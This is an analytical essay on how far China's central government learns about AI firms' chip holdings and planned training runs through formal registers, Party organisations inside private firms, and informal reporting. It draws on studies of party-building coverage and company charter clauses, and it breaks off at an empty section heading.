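# Party committees, state shareholdings and informal reporting as Beijing's sources of knowledge about AI firms

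## What Beijing would need to know about AI firms

Companies build most of China's advanced AI models. Some are large internet groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, while others, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, are younger and do little besides AI. Published rules require these firms to file certain documents with the government and obtain certain permits. Officials can also learn about the firms less formally, through Communist Party organisations inside them, small state shareholdings in some of their subsidiaries, and meetings to which regulators summon their executives. Observers disagree about how much the central government learns through these informal channels about the firms' chips and training plans, beyond what is in the filings and permits.

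The disagreement matters because a government can limit or pause a large training run only if it knows about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would bar each state from conducting training runs above set thresholds and require it to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. China could sign such a treaty in good faith and still break it if a company in Hangzhou began a run that no ministry knew about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify such agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, and any answer has to start from what each government can find out about its own firms.

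### Compute and training runs

A training run is the continuous computation, often lasting weeks, that produces a new AI model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. As the computers work through text, images or other data, they adjust those numbers until the model predicts the data well. Compute is the processing power this takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI.

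Four quantities determine the size of a run:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, an American chip that analysts use as a common unit ("H100-equivalents"), has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run on 10,000 such chips at 40% of top speed would use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. With 100,000 chips and the same efficiency, it would take nine days. So the more chips a firm can bring together, the less time officials would have to notice a run of the same size and respond.

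Sastry and colleagues consider compute an especially good point for regulators to watch. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. An inspector can count those chips, but only if he or she knows where to find them. *How to Catch a GPU* treats detection as possible at a scale of 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that figure rests on a single analysis and the effect of active concealment is very uncertain. A home government has an advantage over a foreign one because it can send inspectors inside, but it still has to know whose chips are there and what they are being used for.

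### The five facts

An official who wanted to limit training runs would need to know five things about each firm:

1. how many advanced chips it controls, whether it owns or rents them;
2. where those chips are;
3. what it uses them for;
4. how large its next training run will be, and when it will start;
5. what the finished model can do.

National statistics do not show how many chips each AI firm has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this matters much more than the country's total, because the decisive question is whether a single Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the leading American runs, about 100,000 by its estimate. Even the total is uncertain, at least to outsiders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion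 and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese officials may well know more than these analysts. But a firm that holds smuggled chips presumably prefers not to write the number down for anyone, since a leak could expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States.

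Some of the chips that Chinese AI firms use are outside China. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres abroad, on Nvidia hardware that US rules keep out of China. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that Washington has since extended its controls to some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The practice may therefore shrink, but while it lasts, a firm's largest training run may take place in a data centre that never needed a Chinese permit.

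The third fact can change from week to week, because a firm can use the same chips to train a model and then to answer users' questions. The fourth is only a plan, recorded in a budget and known to a few managers and engineers, and it changes when chips arrive late or a test run fails. Nobody, including the firm, knows the fifth before training ends, though the firm's engineers can make a fair guess from smaller models.

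### The formal registers and the agencies behind them

Three official procedures bear on these facts. Firms that offer a generative AI service to the public must file it with the internet regulator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers, lists the attachments: a security self-assessment, a service agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Builders of large facilities must pass an energy review, which covers expected energy use, carbon emissions and equipment efficiency. Companies that sell data-centre or cloud services need a telecommunications licence, which covers who may sell but not what customers compute. The published rules for these procedures do not require a firm to state how many advanced chips it controls, what it uses them for, or how large its next run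 will be. The energy review gives partial information on location, for buildings inside China, and the model filing gives some on what the model can do, but only once the model exists.

By 31 October 2026, firms had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, had registered another 955 applications that draw on a model already on file, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Most firms file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that firms file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial one. The second filing is more demanding. Bit Wise found that firms open test accounts for officials before release, and that a model may go through several rounds of adjustment before the CAC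 is satisfied.

The CAC gets early access to models, which many governments lack, but it mostly checks content. The national standard behind the filings, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, ranging from incitement to subvert state power to copyright infringement. The list does not include a model's ability to, say, break into computer networks. The standard covers training data, output and user safeguards, but not the number of chips or the size of the training run.

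The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, sets the rules for energy reviews. Builders must pass one before starting construction, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The NDRC handles only the biggest projects. The dividing line is 500,000 tonnes of standard coal a year, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*, and provincial departments handle projects between 10,000 and 500,000 tonnes. These rules apply to all kinds of investment, though projects related to national security need no review. For a data centre, 500,000 tonnes corresponds to a constant draw of about 460 megawatts at the usual conversion rate for electricity. That would power some 330,000 advanced chips if each needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts,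 including its server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 chips, enough for a leading training run on the CSIS figure, would fall well below the line and go to the province.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and telecommunications, issues the cloud licences and publishes national totals of computing capacity. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reported the ministry's count for June 2025 as 788 exaflops of "intelligent" computing (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) gives a later MIIT figure of 1,882 exaflops. These national totals do not identify which firm could start a very large run next month.

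The national platform in Zhu's report comes closer. It links provincial systems where suppliers offer computing power and customers find it, and by July 2025 it had over 100 suppliers and more than 1,000 registered business users. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) reports that MIIT also planned to have identification systems for linked computing resources by 2026. The platform could in time become a register of who has what computing power. For now it looks more like a marketplace, and a firm that keeps its chips for its own use has no obvious reason to list them.

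The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes draft rules that would cover leading models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters. Under these rules, the ministry would learn about a model or cluster when a firm wanted to take the technology overseas, which may be long after training.

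Provincial and city governments probably know more about firms' physical facilities than any ministry does. Provincial departments carry out most of the energy reviews, and local CAC offices handle the firms' filings. Yu (2026) writes in *China's Approach to AI* that these governments compete to attract talent and invest in high-tech sectors, including AI, under the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. An official whose city has invested in a laboratory is well placed to know about the laboratory's new data centre, but not especially eager to tell Beijing about it.

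### Do party organisations fill the gap?

If the registers leave out most of the five facts, the Party's organisations inside the firms might supply them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, take this view in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), an article proposing that governments license private regulators for AI. They write that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain an internal party apparatus, which gives the party-state "direct visibility into, and perhaps increasingly a say in," what AI companies do and what technology they develop.

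That is one sentence in a long article on another subject, and it rests on two citations, a 2020 book on how China regulates its markets and CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, which describes the Party as strengthening its organisations in companies to gain more oversight and influence. That description gives the Party's aim without showing that it succeeded, and it covers companies in general rather than AI laboratories. Hadfield and Clark also remark, in a footnote elsewhere, that China's AI registry arose partly because the public lacked visibility into corporate AI systems. If the state could already see into the firms through the Party, it would have had less need of a registry for its own information.

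von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, makes a related case: party cells, state shareholdings and pressure tactics leave the independence of China's technology companies in doubt. This may well be right. It concerns control, though, and a state can have a great deal of power over a firm while knowing little about its data centres.

Sceptics regard party organisations in private firms as largely ceremonial. Asia Times reported that over 92% of China's 500 largest private enterprises host a party unit, but that in most businesses the branches do little more than hold study sessions and social gatherings. It added that this may be changing under Xi Jinping. An older South China Morning Post article, *Why PR chiefs are running Communist Party branches at China tech firms*, cites an observer who says that private companies usually put their head of public relations or human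 resources in charge of the committee, and that it has little influence on management. Hawes (2022), in *Has the Communist Party of China increased its control over private corporations?*, also disputes the common press account that the Party has greatly increased its control over private firms.

A head of public relations has no particular reason to know how large the next training run will be, but the members of even a fairly inactive party branch may include the engineers who run the cluster. Whether a branch influences management is a separate question from whether information about chips passes through it, and most of the argument has been about influence.

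### Four steps from firm to ministry

For information to be of use to the government, four things have to happen:

1. Someone in the channel has the information.
2. That person passes it on.
3. The recipient understands it.
4. It reaches a body that can act.

Suppose an engineer who belongs to the firm's party branch learns that a run using 50,000 chips will start in March. That is the first of four steps. The engineer must then tell the branch secretary, perhaps unprompted and in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Next, the secretary, or the district party official who reads the secretary's report, must recognise that 50,000 chips is a lot. Finally, the district party office must send the report to a body such as the NDRC or the CAC, when it could as easily file it under party-building, the Party's routine work of setting up and running its organisations. A channel that is fairly good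 at every step can still be poor overall. If each step worked seven times in ten, independently of the others, the information would arrive about one time in four.

The test applies to standing knowledge, meaning what reaches the government in the ordinary course of things, and not to what officials could find out on demand. Few people doubt that Chinese officials could call in the head of an AI company tomorrow, ask how many chips it has, and get some kind of answer. But an official would have to think of asking, pick the right firm, and either get a true answer or have a way to check it. The answer would also have to come in time, which is not guaranteed if a run on 100,000 chips takes nine days.

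What Beijing would need to know depends on what it is trying to do. To carry out an announced pause, it could order every large firm to report its chips and planned training runs, and the power to ask might be enough, provided the firms answered honestly. To catch a firm that had decided to train in secret, it would need to know something already. Hadfield and Clark's claim of "direct visibility" is about what the government already knows. Their next claim, that Chinese regulators can intervene directly in the technology's development, is about power, and it could be true even if the first were not.

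## How a Communist Party organisation works inside a private firm

Whether a private company in China has to maintain a party organisation depends on how many Party members work there. Many writers, including Hadfield and Clark, state that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain one, which is wrong as a general rule but close to the truth for a large technology firm.

### When a firm must have one

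The legal basis is Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). It calls for a party organisation in companies, in accordance with the Party's Constitution, and requires the company to "provide necessary conditions to facilitate the activities of the Party organization." The article does not define these conditions. Presumably they include a room, some working time and a little money, since Article 17 uses nearly the same words about the trade union. Article 18 gives the party organisation no right to see the firm's accounts or plans. Older writing cites the clause as Article 19, its number before the 2023 revision, as in China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

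Article 30 of the Party Constitution, in the English text China Daily (2023) published, calls for a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full Party members. A company with three members needs a branch, the smallest unit, rather than a committee. von Carnap goes too far in writing that a 2005 amendment to the Company Law made party units mandatory, since a company with fewer than three members needs none. Elliott Zaagman, a writer and executive coach, wrote more carefully in 2018 that people in private firms "viewed" active committees as mandatory. He also quoted Wang Xiaochuan, then head of the search engine Sogou, telling an audience that there might be "a request to establish a Party committee within your company". Wang evidently did not think that every technology firm already had one.

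Enforcement is also loose. In *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, a study of the country's 100 largest internet firms, Ma (2024) notes that some firms with three party members have no party organisation. They may have nobody suitable to lead it, or their employees may never have transferred their membership from a previous workplace. Officials have seldom punished such firms, particularly those that attract little attention. Officials can also press for a party organisation where the rules do not require one. An internet firm with fewer than three members is very likely to share a branch with neighbouring firms if it publishes content or matters to the economy. In 2020, five internet companies in Dezhou, Shandong province, formed such a branch with six members between them.

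The Party's central leadership has long pushed for a wider party presence in private firms. In 2012 the General Office of the Central Committee issued an opinion, a policy directive to lower party bodies, on party-building in these firms (reprinted in Chinese, with a partial English translation, in Backer 2013). It told local party committees to work towards having Party members in every private firm with 50 or more employees, and a party organisation in every firm that met the conditions for one. Where a firm did not meet them, the committees could send an instructor, name a liaison officer, or start with a trade union or youth league. A 2020 opinion, translated by CSIS (*中共中央办公厅印发《关于加强新时代民营经济统战工作的意见》*), deals with "united front" work, the Party's effort to win over people outside its ranks, and mainly targets owners and investors. It adds little on party organisations beyond a call to strengthen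 them. The Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, repeated that call in July 2026, according to People's Daily's *China unveils guidelines to strengthen social work* (2026).

The three-member threshold probably makes no practical difference for the larger AI firms. Few companies with several hundred engineers, most of them graduates of Chinese universities, would employ fewer than three Party members.

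### Size and leadership

According to Ma, a branch usually has 3 to 50 members, a general branch 50 to 100, and a committee more than 100. A higher party body can approve a committee for a smaller firm if it sees a need. The Chinese Communist Party's regulations on branches, *中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）*, also limit a branch to about 50 members. A large company therefore has a committee at the top and many branches below it. An engineer who runs a computing cluster would normally belong to one of these branches, perhaps with the rest of the department. Anything the engineer mentioned there would have to pass through the firm's own committee before it reached anyone outside.

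Members elect the leadership for three to five years, and the higher party body approves the choice of secretary. Under the 2012 opinion, local bodies should look for candidates for secretary first inside the firm, among the people who run production, operations or management. They may also put forward officials, managers from state-owned firms or former soldiers, or recruit someone on the open market. The main owner may also serve as secretary, but a large firm should then have a full-time deputy secretary.

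In practice, the party secretary is usually a senior manager. Ma quotes official figures from 2021 showing that this was true of 76.7% of the 722 internet firms that cyberspace administrations had listed as important. Employees of leading e-commerce, entertainment and social media platforms told Zaagman that their companies were putting more emphasis on the chief executive's role as chair of the party committee. The South China Morning Post's observer saw heads of public relations and human resources serving as secretaries, which may fit the same pattern because they are often senior managers.

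This can make the secretary a poor source of information about a firm's chips. A founder who is also secretary knows how many chips the firm has and what it plans to do with them, but has a strong incentive to report only what suits the firm. A head of human resources may have less at stake, but also knows less. Ma describes a similar problem from earlier research, in which managers easily sidestep a secretary who is not one of them, while a senior manager in the post tends to put business first and repeat the leadership's speeches. Ma believes that this has changed since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012.

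The 2012 opinion offers some protection to a secretary who falls out with the owner. The firm should notify the next party body up before it changes or ends the secretary's employment contract, and that body should step in if the secretary suffers for upholding principles. Local party bodies that can afford it may pay the secretary an allowance, but the salary still comes from the firm.

### What members do

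Most of a party organisation's work concerns people. Under the Party Constitution, its tasks are to organise the study of party theory and policy, supervise members, hold sessions of criticism and self-criticism, recruit new members, and listen to what employees think of the Party. In a private firm it also leads the trade union and the youth league. The 2012 opinion adds settling disputes between staff and management and building a "company culture" on socialist values. In an ordinary month, a member therefore probably attends a study session or two, pays membership dues and perhaps goes to a social event.

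Ma describes "integrated and joint party-building", in which the party organisations of several companies hold events together. Dianchu and 4399, two online gaming firms in Xiamen, have done this. The events can include site visits and exchanges on professional subjects, and firms use them to make contacts. An engineer could plausibly hear about another company's new cluster at one, as at a trade conference.

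Two suggestions in the 2012 opinion bring the party organisation closest to the firm's business. It says the party organisation and managers should study together, partly to discuss the firm's production and operations. It also says firms should "explore" letting the party secretary attend important management meetings. In Chinese policy documents, "explore" invites local experiments but does not require them. A secretary who attended these meetings would hear about a large purchase of chips, and could hear about a training run if managers discussed it.

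Much of the information in this system passes from the government to the firm, so officials learn nothing about the firm from it. Xu, Zhan and Li (2020) concluded from a survey of private companies that party organisations help firms pick up policy changes sooner and more accurately. This gives owners a reason to welcome these organisations.

### To whom the unit reports

A private firm's location, size and industry determine which local party body its party organisation normally reports to. Under the 2012 opinion, a development zone or industrial park with many private firms should have its own party committee to supervise them. Small, scattered firms come under the township or urban street. Firms in a specialised industry may answer to a committee attached to the relevant government department or trade association. For larger firms, the organisation department (the Party's personnel office)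 at county level or above can deal directly with the party organisation. The department can take over supervision altogether if the firm is influential and has many party members.

Ma describes party committees for the internet sector at county, city and provincial level, which have no counterpart in industries such as cars or textiles. By 2021 they existed in every province and in nearly 80% of prefecture-level cities. The local cyberspace administration runs each committee, and the administration's director both heads the committee and serves as deputy director of the local propaganda department. The official who supervises an AI firm's party organisation may therefore also run the office that handles the firm's model filings. This arrangement is fair evidence for the view that the party-state sees well into these firms, because the supervising official is a regulator rather than someone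 who knows only party affairs.

The link to Beijing is weaker. Ma stresses that central party bodies have no direct dealings with the internet-sector committees and must work through their own local offices. The committees also cannot routinely organise activities inside firms. According to Ma, they sit below another local body, the committee for private firms and social organisations, whose head is also a deputy head of the local organisation department. Chinascope's *China Moves to Expand and Politicize Social Work Workforce* notes that the Party set up a Central Social Work Department in 2023. Since the guidelines of July 2026 treat party-building in new types of economic organisation as part of social work, responsibility for private firms seems to be moving from the organisation departments to the new department. Neither planning officials nor the industry ministry are part of the chain,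 whichever department leads it.

An AI laboratory might come under any of these local bodies. If it offers a chatbot to the public, the internet-sector committee would be a natural supervisor. If it rents a floor in a technology park and sells models to businesses, the park committee might supervise it instead, and the link to the cyberspace administration would disappear.

### What goes into the reports

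The published rules provide for regular reports, mostly about party-building itself. Under the 2012 opinion, secretaries should report on their work both to the party body above and to the firm's own members and employees, who then assess them. City and county party leaders must cover party-building in private firms when they report on their own performance. The Yinchuan government's *关于实施“五强五促”行动加强非公有制企业和社会组织党建工作的指导意见*, a guidance document from the Ningxia region in north-western China, illustrates the local routine. Supervising committees draw up a plan at the start of the year and hold reviews at the end, where secretaries report on their work. Industry committees meet at least once a quarter and survey the state of party-building in their firms. If a sizeable firm could have a party organisation but does not, the committee's leaders should look into it themselves.

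The 2012 opinion does not require the secretary to report the firm's investments, equipment or research. It also does not prescribe a form for the reports, so a local committee could add questions on these subjects. But the committee has little incentive to do so, because its superiors judge it on party-building.

Ma writes that party organisations let the Party follow a firm's content moderation, recruitment of editors and investment plans. If that holds for AI firms, the Party could learn of a large chip order from an investment plan, though the plan would not show what the firm will run on the chips. Ma is more specific about two other kinds of report. Local party bodies hear about employees' opinions and grievances, and secretaries pass on the firm's difficulties, such as trouble with hiring or unfair competition, because higher party bodies can help to solve them.

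A firm short of chips or electricity would have a similar reason to tell officials, and its report might show roughly how much computing power it wanted. A firm that already had enough would have nothing to ask for. Officials would therefore learn mainly what firms want them to know, and would be very unlikely to learn about a secret training run this way.

Party organisations also supply information about owners. The 2012 opinion requires officials to ask a firm's party organisation for its view before the owner receives an honour or a political post, such as a seat in a people's congress. The 2020 opinion has a similar rule for political posts. The 2012 opinion lists what officials should consider: political attitudes, obedience to the law, personal morals, social responsibility and support for party-building. Officials may therefore learn a good deal about a founder's loyalty from such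 an assessment without learning anything about the firm's data centre.

### The contrast with state-owned firms

In a state-owned firm, the board or the managers may decide important matters only after the party committee has discussed them, according to central rules issued in 2019 and translated by CSIS. These matters include the firm's strategy, its medium- and long-term plans, and questions of principle in large investments. The firm must write this procedure into its articles of association. One person generally serves as both party secretary and chair of the board, and party leaders who sit on the board must carry out the party organisation's decisions. The rules also allow a temporary party organisation for a research and development team.

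If a state-owned company wanted to build a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips, the project would almost certainly be large enough to come before its party committee, and there would be a record of the discussion. In a private firm, the same project could go from the engineers to the founder to the supplier without any party body considering it. The party secretary might hear of it, or might even be the founder, but no published rule would require the firm to submit it to the party organisation. Ma states explicitly that party organisations cannot make decisions about a private firm's daily management.

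The revised Company Law keeps this distinction. Lewis and Wang, two lawyers who reviewed it, point out that the Party must now play a leading role in state-funded companies, including foreign-invested ones in which the state holds a controlling share. A 1% golden share is far smaller than a controlling share.

The Party Constitution gives a party organisation in a private firm the task of guiding and overseeing the firm's observance of state laws. At present this does little to help Beijing learn about training runs, because firms have no published duty to declare them. The task could matter much more if Beijing passed a law against training runs above a certain size. The party secretary would then have a formal reason to ask about the next run, and would share some of the blame if the firm broke the law.

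Matthew Johnson would regard the formal contrast as misleading. In *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (2023), a Hoover Institution essay, he argues that the Party controls companies largely through opaque means outside the law, and that private firms are no longer private in any meaningful sense. He sees the main instrument as the Party's discipline inspection system, which investigates members for corruption or disloyalty. A Party member who runs a company's data centres may answer an inspector's questions far more fully than a regulator's. But inspectors investigate people they already have some reason to suspect, and Johnson writes mostly about how the Party makes firms comply. His essay shows how the Party could make a firm disclose how many chips it has, but not whether any official has asked.

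### Alibaba, ByteDance and the younger laboratories

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has one of the better-documented party organisations. Ma dates its first branch to 2000 and counts 3,300 members in 2018. For the same year, von Carnap gives more than 7,000 members in 200 units, or about 35 per unit. The two counts may cover different parts of the group. Johnson also describes complex party organisations at Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant Group, and adds that companies rarely disclose them to investors. Two decades of party-building and good relations with the Party did not stop regulators from fining Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for monopolistic practices.

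ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers, has an internal party structure that Johnson finds opaque even after a good deal of hostile press coverage. Von Carnap includes it among companies with party units and mentions some initial resistance. Tencent and Baidu are also among von Carnap's examples. Johnson warns that much of the public information on such organisations cannot be independently verified. A membership total also does not show whether the people who buy chips and schedule training runs are Party members. The proportion of Party members can be high near the top of a company. Ma reports that at 37 Interactive Entertainment, an online gaming firm, 46% of senior managers belonged to the Party.

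The same rules apply to younger laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax. Each must have a branch once it employs three full Party members, but might have gone without one for a time for the reasons Ma gives. A small laboratory's party organisation may be better informed than a giant's, even if it does less and has no full-time staff. In a laboratory with 30 Party members, for example, the secretary and the engineers who manage the cluster would belong to the same branch and probably eat in the same canteen, whereas at Alibaba they might never meet.

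### The design against the four steps

On paper, a Party organisation does best at the first step, which is having a member who knows the relevant information. Under the 2012 opinion, local bodies are meant to recruit technical specialists and managers as well as production workers, and the Party secretary at an important internet firm is usually a senior manager. A large AI company quite likely has a Party member who knows the size of the next training run.

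The branch is much less certain to pass the information on. Branches in state-owned firms must promptly report "important situations" to the party body above them. A secretary in a private firm who felt bound by the same duty would still have to decide that a training run was important enough to report, even though the firm regarded it as a trade secret and routine reports dealt with study sessions and recruitment. Fear of party discipline might persuade members to report it, but they have little reason to think they could be punished for keeping quiet as long as no published rule limits training runs.

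An official from the cyberspace administration, who is used to examining models, might well understand what the 50,000 chips in the report meant, but a party worker in an industrial park might not. The 2012 opinion sets a minimum of three days' training a year for secretaries, on subjects including party policy, work with employees and business management. The Ningxia guidance lists the limited ability of party workers among the problems it aims to solve.

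The internet-sector committees matter most at the last step, getting a report to a body that can act, because a report to them has already reached a local regulator. It would still have to pass through the provincial cyberspace administration to reach Beijing, and then go to the NDRC or MIIT if it concerned chips or electricity rather than content. A report sent through a park committee would have further to go.

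Beijing could make better use of this structure without changing it. The CAC could have its local offices instruct the internet-sector committees to ask every firm's party secretary how many chips the firm controls and when its next large training run will start. In about three-quarters of the important internet firms, the secretary is a senior manager, who could find out within a day but would share the firm's reasons for giving a misleading answer.

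## What research on party organisations in private firms has found

Estimates of the share of private Chinese firms with a party organisation range from about 7% to more than 90%, mostly because they count different sets of firms. For large AI companies, the high figures are closer to the truth. Researchers know much less about what these organisations do.

### Coverage

Press reports often cite a figure from the Party's Organisation Department that 68% of non-state firms had party organisations at the end of 2016. Hawes rejects this figure as wildly inaccurate, concluding from the Party's own annual statistics that only about 7% of all private firms had a party branch.

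Both figures can be based on roughly the same number of branches. According to Hawes, the number of private firms with a branch fell by some 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019, which implies a fall from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million. If 1.9 million firms were 68% of the total, China would have had only 2.8 million non-state firms. *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020), by the American think tank MacroPolo, puts the number of private firms in 2018 at 15.6 million. The Organisation Department must have left most of them out of its count, presumably the shops, workshops and other small businesses that would have lowered the percentage.

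Surveys give figures in between. The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, through which the Party deals with private business, regularly surveys thousands of firms. MacroPolo reports that 48.3% of the 3,973 firms in the 2018 survey had a party organisation, up from 35.6% in 2012. This sample must also lean towards larger firms, because 48.3% of 15.6 million would be about 7.5 million firms, five times the official count. The share was 31.5% in southern China and 58.7% in the north-west, and 61.7% among manufacturers and 26.2% in wholesale and retail. Of the firms without a party organisation, 84% said this was because they employed too few Party members.

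| Firms counted | Year | Share with a party organisation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private firms | about 2019 | about 7% | Hawes |
| Surveyed private firms, southern China | 2018 | 31.5% | MacroPolo |
| Surveyed private firms, whole country | 2018 | 48.3% | MacroPolo |
| Non-state firms in the Organisation Department's count | 2016 | 68% | Organisation Department |
| Private firms among the top 100 internet firms | 2020 | 85.4% | Ma |
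| 500 largest private firms | 2019 | 92.4% | MacroPolo |
| Internet firms that officials listed as important | 2021 | 100% | official figures in Ma |

Von Carnap's memo has the newest count, citing official figures of 1.6 million party cells in private companies by 2023, and gives an average coverage of more than 90%. These two numbers cannot both describe all private firms, since 1.6 million is 90% of fewer than 1.8 million and China has far more private firms than that. The number of firms with a cell is below 1.6 million, because a single company can have hundreds of cells. The 90% probably describes large companies. For the technology industry, von Carnap reports expert estimates close to 100%.

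The sources also disagree about the trend. The Federation's survey shows steady growth under Xi Jinping, but Hawes finds that by 2019 the official count had dropped below its level before Xi took office. The count may have fallen because many small firms closed or because officials removed inactive branches from their lists. If the 2023 figure of 1.6 million is comparable with the earlier counts, the number has hardly changed since 2019. According to MacroPolo, coverage of the 500 largest firms stayed at 92% to 93% for several years, so it had little room to grow.

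The low figures are therefore weak evidence about Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, or even about the younger AI laboratories, which are very different from the typical firm without a party branch.

### Internet firms and data centres

Ma looked for party organisations in the top 100 internet firms of 2020, as ranked by an industry association and MIIT's information centre. Only 18 of the 100 mentioned party-building on their websites, so Ma searched news sites for the rest. Eleven of the firms were state-owned, and 76 of the 89 private ones had a party organisation.

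All of the top 30 had a party organisation, but so did eight of the nine private firms ranked between 91st and 100th, including a travel site and two makers of online games. Ma concludes that a firm's line of business predicts whether it has a party organisation better than its economic weight does. Ma finds that firms that publish content, or run platforms where others publish it, are very likely to have one whatever their size. A laboratory that offers a chatbot to the public would presumably fall into this group.

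The 13 firms for which Ma found no sign of a party organisation are mostly in other lines of business, such as logistics, recruitment and steel trading. But two of them, Doctor Peng and Beijing Sinnet, run internet data centres, and a third is a cloud company in Hangzhou. Such firms would know whose chips are in which building. The Party may have paid less attention to companies that rent out computing facilities than to companies that shape public opinion, but three firms are a very small sample, another cloud company on the list does have a party organisation, and Ma warns that a firm may have one without publicising it.

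The study's best example of direct pressure is Sina Weibo, a microblogging platform that set up its party committee in 2015 under pressure from party bodies in Beijing and placed Party members in content-moderation jobs. According to Ma, party organisations also recommend members for important technical posts. At a news portal belonging to Wenzhou's city newspaper, 59.3% of the people in core posts, which included technical development, were Party members in 2018. If AI companies follow the same practice, the people who run their clusters are more likely than other employees to be Party members.

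Of the 76 private firms that had a party organisation, 57 set up their first in 2013 or later, and 38 of those 57 were older companies. Sohu, a news and entertainment company dating from 1998, set one up in 2014. Ma interprets the timing as showing when the Party most wanted control over internet firms. Some of the companies may also have grown large enough to attract attention in those years.

### Party clauses in company charters

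The most detailed evidence on what private firms have conceded to the Party comes from their charters (articles of association). In 2015 the Party began a campaign to have state-owned firms write its role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, searched the charters of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen for such amendments made between 2015 and 2018. Private firms did not have to take part, and Lin and Milhaupt found no official statement from those years suggesting that they should. Even so, 143 of the 2,438 private firms (5.9%) amended their charters. About 10% of the state-owned firms had not amended theirs by the end of 2018, although they were required to.

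The official template contained ten provisions, and private firms picked the mild ones. Nearly all of the private adopters promised to set up a party committee and to follow the Party's constitution, and 80% promised to fund party activities. Far fewer accepted the provisions that would tell the committee something about the business:

- 36.6% agreed that the board would consult the party committee before major decisions;
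- 13.8% agreed that management would do so;
- 3.4% agreed to have a full-time deputy party secretary, whom Lin and Milhaupt describe as a way for the Party to monitor the firm from day to day.

About 53 private firms in the sample, or 2%, had charters that gave the party committee a right to be consulted by the board, and about five had charters that provided for a full-time deputy secretary. A committee with the right to be consulted would probably hear about a very large purchase of chips before the company ordered them. A firm without such a clause might still consult its committee informally. However, Lin and Milhaupt found that only three of the 113 state-owned firms that had not amended their charters consulted the committee in practice, which gives some reason to doubt that informal consultation is common.

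Politically connected private firms were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt a clause, a sizeable difference when the average adoption rate is 5.9%. Lin and Milhaupt count a firm as connected if its chief executive or a director has held a government or party post at or above the rank of division head. Connections had only a weak effect on which provisions a firm chose, and that effect disappeared when the researchers measured connections differently. Lin and Milhaupt therefore see many of the amendments as "noisy" signals of loyalty. The firm wants the Party to notice its goodwill, but the clause is weak evidence of how much say the firm will give the Party.

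Direct state shareholding had a clearer effect. Each additional percentage point of state ownership raised the probability of adoption by about 0.3 percentage points and was also associated with more provisions, particularly on personnel.

The study does not cover Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance, which had no shares listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Among the firms it does cover, large private firms adopted much the same provisions as state-owned firms, while small ones kept to the symbolic provisions, which suggests that a technology giant might concede more than the average. But only 16.5% of information technology firms adopted provisions, one of the lowest rates of any industry, compared with 30.4% of all listed firms, including state-owned ones. Chen and Lin (2021) add that managers have been unwilling to accept political interference, especially in companies registered outside China.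 The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are registered in the Cayman Islands, although their party organisations are in the Chinese businesses under them.

Pressure on private firms has increased since these amendments. According to a 2019 commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, the securities regulator's governance code of September 2018 made party organisations compulsory in companies listed in mainland China. In December 2019 the central leadership called on private firms to set up party committees, which Lin and Milhaupt describe as the first such call. The share of firms with a consultation clause may well be higher than 2% now.

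### Influence or symbolism

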